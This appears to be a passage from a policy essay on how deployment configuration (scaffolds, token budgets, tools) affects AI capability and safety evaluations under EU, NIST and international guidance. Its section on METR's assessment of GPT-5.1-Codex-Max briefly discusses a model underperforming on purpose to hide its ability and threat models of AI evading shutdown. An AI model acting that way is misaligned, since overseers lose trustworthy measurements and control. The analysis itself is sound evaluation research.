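Before release, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report with the system prompt, the elicitation methods, and the scores across versions and test settings. The report must also state how the developer assumes others will build the model into products, and the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for safety would no longer hold. The last item is close to a list of transport assumptions. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

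### When a change requires a new assessment

Changing a model's configuration can require a new assessment even if the network stays the same. Developers must update their report when something has "materially undermined" their case for safety. The European Commission's examples include access to additional tools, more computing power per task, and changes in how products use the model. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish a full reassessment before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

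Much depends on the word "materially", and a developer may not be able to tell whether a change is material without running the test. Larger token budgets raised scores substantially on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. In Gringras's experiments, much of the damage from one scaffold occurred because it did not pass the answer options to worker calls, a detail few developers would have thought worth reporting.

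Each company that signs the code must also write its own safety framework that names and justifies trigger points for lighter tests between full assessments. The company can define these points by time, training compute, user access, computing power per task, or affordances, meaning the tools and access that let a model act. METR (2025) includes trigger points for both lighter and full evaluations in a template that developers can adapt. But the code doesn't require the lighter tests to match the expected scaffolding and tools, so a developer could respond to a new tool by running a quick benchmark without it.

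The code also contains a transport rule, which lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The developer must also not know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk.

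Equal scores are weak evidence if the benchmarks were run with only one scaffold. In tests by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored within 3 points of each other in OpenCode but 49 points apart in CORE-Agent. The code partly guards against this by applying its elicitation standards to these benchmarks and requiring a safety margin for measurement error. But the margin has to be wide enough to cover scaffolds that the developer didn't try.

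### American and international guidance

American documents describe the configuration as part of the system. A Federal Register notice (2026) defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools". The European chapter applies to model providers, not system providers, although it tells them to consider the software that others may foreseeably build around a model.

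In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and lists deployers, developers and outside evaluators among its main readers. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft calls for comparability across models and external validity tied to real-world use, and advises against applying results beyond their intended scope.

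The NIST AI 800-2 draft doesn't require evaluators to test for either the best case or the expected use. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes its remark that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The draft also warns that a statistical analysis may leave out variation from prompt format and task environment. The resulting error margin could be narrow and still give no information about results under another configuration.

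The Princeton researchers want evaluators to measure that variation by rewording instructions, changing data formats and making tools fail on purpose. They base this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which agents often handled tool failures but had trouble with harmless rewording. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The researchers also suggest that evaluators say whether a claim assumes human review, since an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time may be good enough only if a person reviews its work.

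The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its July 2026 guide on the NIST draft. The guide advises evaluators to match test conditions to actual use "as far as is practical", but allows them to tune the prompt to each model if they want an upper bound. Scoring should stay the same in either case. The guide also advises evaluators to record the reasoning effort, the safeguards and the company that hosts the model, because the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts. It doesn't cover the interpretation of results, or agent and propensity tests, where configuration has had some of its largest effects.

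The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but outsiders can't tell what it requires. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced the finished framework on August 3 without disclosing the document or the testing metrics.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of guidelines, is stricter about configurations. It covers randomised trials that give some people access to an AI system and compare their work with that of people without it. It recommends treating a single trial as "informative about a specific configuration", not about AI in general. It notes that many existing trial guidelines assume a treatment that stays the same, while AI systems change through updates, new prompts and further training. It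 therefore advises researchers to fix the model version for the length of a study. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the supplier may no longer sell that version by the time the results appear. In November 2026 NIST asked for comments on its own draft about evaluating uplift, the improvement in people's performance that such trials measure.

### What developers and researchers report

Published results often lack the details needed to apply any of this advice. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit reported in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* because two papers could report different scores for the same model name on the same benchmark, and readers could not tell whether the scaffold, the sampling settings, the choice of tasks or the version of the scoring program caused the difference.

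Developers of leading models disclose parts of the configuration in system cards, the reports they publish with a new model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reporting with the European rule on elicitation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in some tests related to biological and other weapons. These details help a reader judge how hard Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities, but they are less useful to a customer who will run each task once on a fixed budget.

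Three examples from 2026 show how much a line about the configuration can change a figure's meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card states that its replay estimates leave out the other safeguards, and the GPT-6 Astra card states that the replayed tasks came from OpenAI's own staff. Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 incident states that the cyber safeguards were off. Without those lines, readers might take the figures as forecasts for ordinary customers.

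For agents, one score may not serve both to compare models and to show what the best systems can do. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends a standard scaffold for the first purpose and leading products such as Claude Code for the second. METR found that Claude Code had no clear advantage over METR's own scaffolds, which suggests that a commercial product isn't always the stronger choice. NIST's guidance on cheating in agent tests also suggests that each benchmark standardise what agents may use. Without such a rule, two scores may not be comparable. Liu and Han, for example, discarded runs in which agents had downloaded the published fix.

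### Carrying a safety conclusion to a new model

In late 2025 METR used an explicit transport argument to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that further incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to create two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that acquires resources and evades shutdown without human help.

METR first argued that the new model was an incremental improvement, with "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". Its time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, fitted the existing trend. METR then projected the trend six months ahead and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even a horizon of 20 hours would be too short for either danger.

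The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

| What the argument needs | METR's support for it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no new access or role that makes it more dangerous | OpenAI's statements | OpenAI lets it do security-critical work without human oversight |
| The model shows its real ability in tests | A review of its reasoning, and OpenAI's statements about training | The model underperforms on purpose and hides it |
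| METR's configuration is close to the best available | Checks on token budget and two other scaffolds, and OpenAI's statement that it shared its best techniques | Someone builds a much better scaffold |
| Agents do no better in real settings than on METR's tasks | Experience with earlier agents | A specialised product outperforms the general scaffold |
| Progress stays on trend | Several years of data | A breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power |

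In selection-diagram terms, METR left out the nodes for affordances, architecture and training incentives because it believed any differences there were too small to matter. Much of the support for those omissions came from OpenAI. METR says it assumed the company's assurances were true and did not verify them independently. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before publication.

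Training incentives affect what a test score means. If training had rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes might not reflect the same ability as a similar horizon for GPT-5. METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance but called its evidence on this point weak.

METR could check the assumption about configuration more directly. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. In OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the estimated horizon was under an hour, well below the main result, though METR couldn't run exactly the same tasks. These checks matter because a better configuration that lengthened the horizon by about half would raise the projection from 13.4 to 20 hours if nothing else changed. On hacking tasks, AISI found that a larger token budget alone could lengthen the horizon about sevenfold.

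The assumption about real settings is harder to defend for every possible product. METR points out that agents that solved hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine or organised a party. This is good evidence about general agents in messy surroundings, but weaker evidence about a scaffold built for one job, such as the one in which Claude Opus 4.6's score on reproducing research rose from 82 to 100 per cent.

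METR also assessed only what the model can do, not its alignment or the risk of misuse, so a firm couldn't use this conclusion to estimate how often the model would break confidentiality rules. The projection ran only to April 2026, so any later claim of safety needs a new argument.

### Is it practical to test every configuration?

Requiring a full evaluation of every deployed configuration would be unworkable. Under the European Commission's chapter, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of large-scale risks. The software company in the bookkeeping example changes its scaffold every month, or about every 21 working days, so each evaluation would end just as the next version came out. A developer with thousands of business customers would face that problem thousands of times, often without permission to see what the customers had built. Evaluators might also do more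 good by spending the money on better tests of a few configurations.

The objection has less force against tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model that fails a task in the strongest configuration can be assumed to fail it in all the weaker ones, however many there are. This reasoning doesn't work for propensities. A model can be safer in an elaborate scaffold than in a simple one, or the reverse, so the result from one configuration doesn't show how badly the model could behave in the others.

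For propensities, developers can test the most widely used configurations and those with the most dangerous tools, then repeat the tests when something important changes. The European code already works roughly like this, and it doesn't require developers to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Deployers can run a short test after each update. Sixty tasks without a breach may be enough evidence for an agent that drafts routine letters, but far too little for one that can make payments.

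These replies still leave somebody to decide which changes are important before testing them. A sensible default would be to treat any new tool, any loss of human review and any large increase in budget as important until a quick test suggests otherwise. The evidence on prompts and scaffolds suggests that this rule would still miss some harmful changes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question which steps evaluators with little money should put first.

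### Who should test what

Unlike a deployer, a developer can run the model without safeguards, pay for very large token budgets and compare many scaffolds, but only the deployer knows which tools its agent has, what instructions it receives, what work it does and who checks the results. The European code reflects this split by requiring developers to describe how products use their models only as far as they know. It also encourages developers to share information with the companies that build those products, but the chapter doesn't require those companies to test anything.

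For the bookkeeping agent, the developer could publish results for the bare interface and for a general agent with file access, along with the budget, prompts and safeguards used for each. It could add that the results don't apply to agents that send payments. The software company would test its own agent after each change of scaffold. The accounting firm would check a sample of finished jobs and report serious failures to the developer and the software company.

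NIST has begun writing guidance for the deployer's part of this work. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST AI 200-2, an August draft that gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own tests instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all" ones. Like the benchmark guide, it is a draft, and it doesn't require deployers to test.

A deployer also has to decide what to do when its evidence no longer fits its product. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose that institutions write a "Validity Case" for each claim they rely on. It would state the claim, the evidence and its limits, and what follows if the evidence fails, such as a narrower permitted use or a review of past decisions. They focus mainly on claims about people, such as whether a job applicant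 is diligent, but they also want the evidence to cover the workflow in which an institution uses the system. An accounting firm could apply this idea by letting a newly updated agent draft reconciliations but not post them to the ledger until someone has tested the new version.
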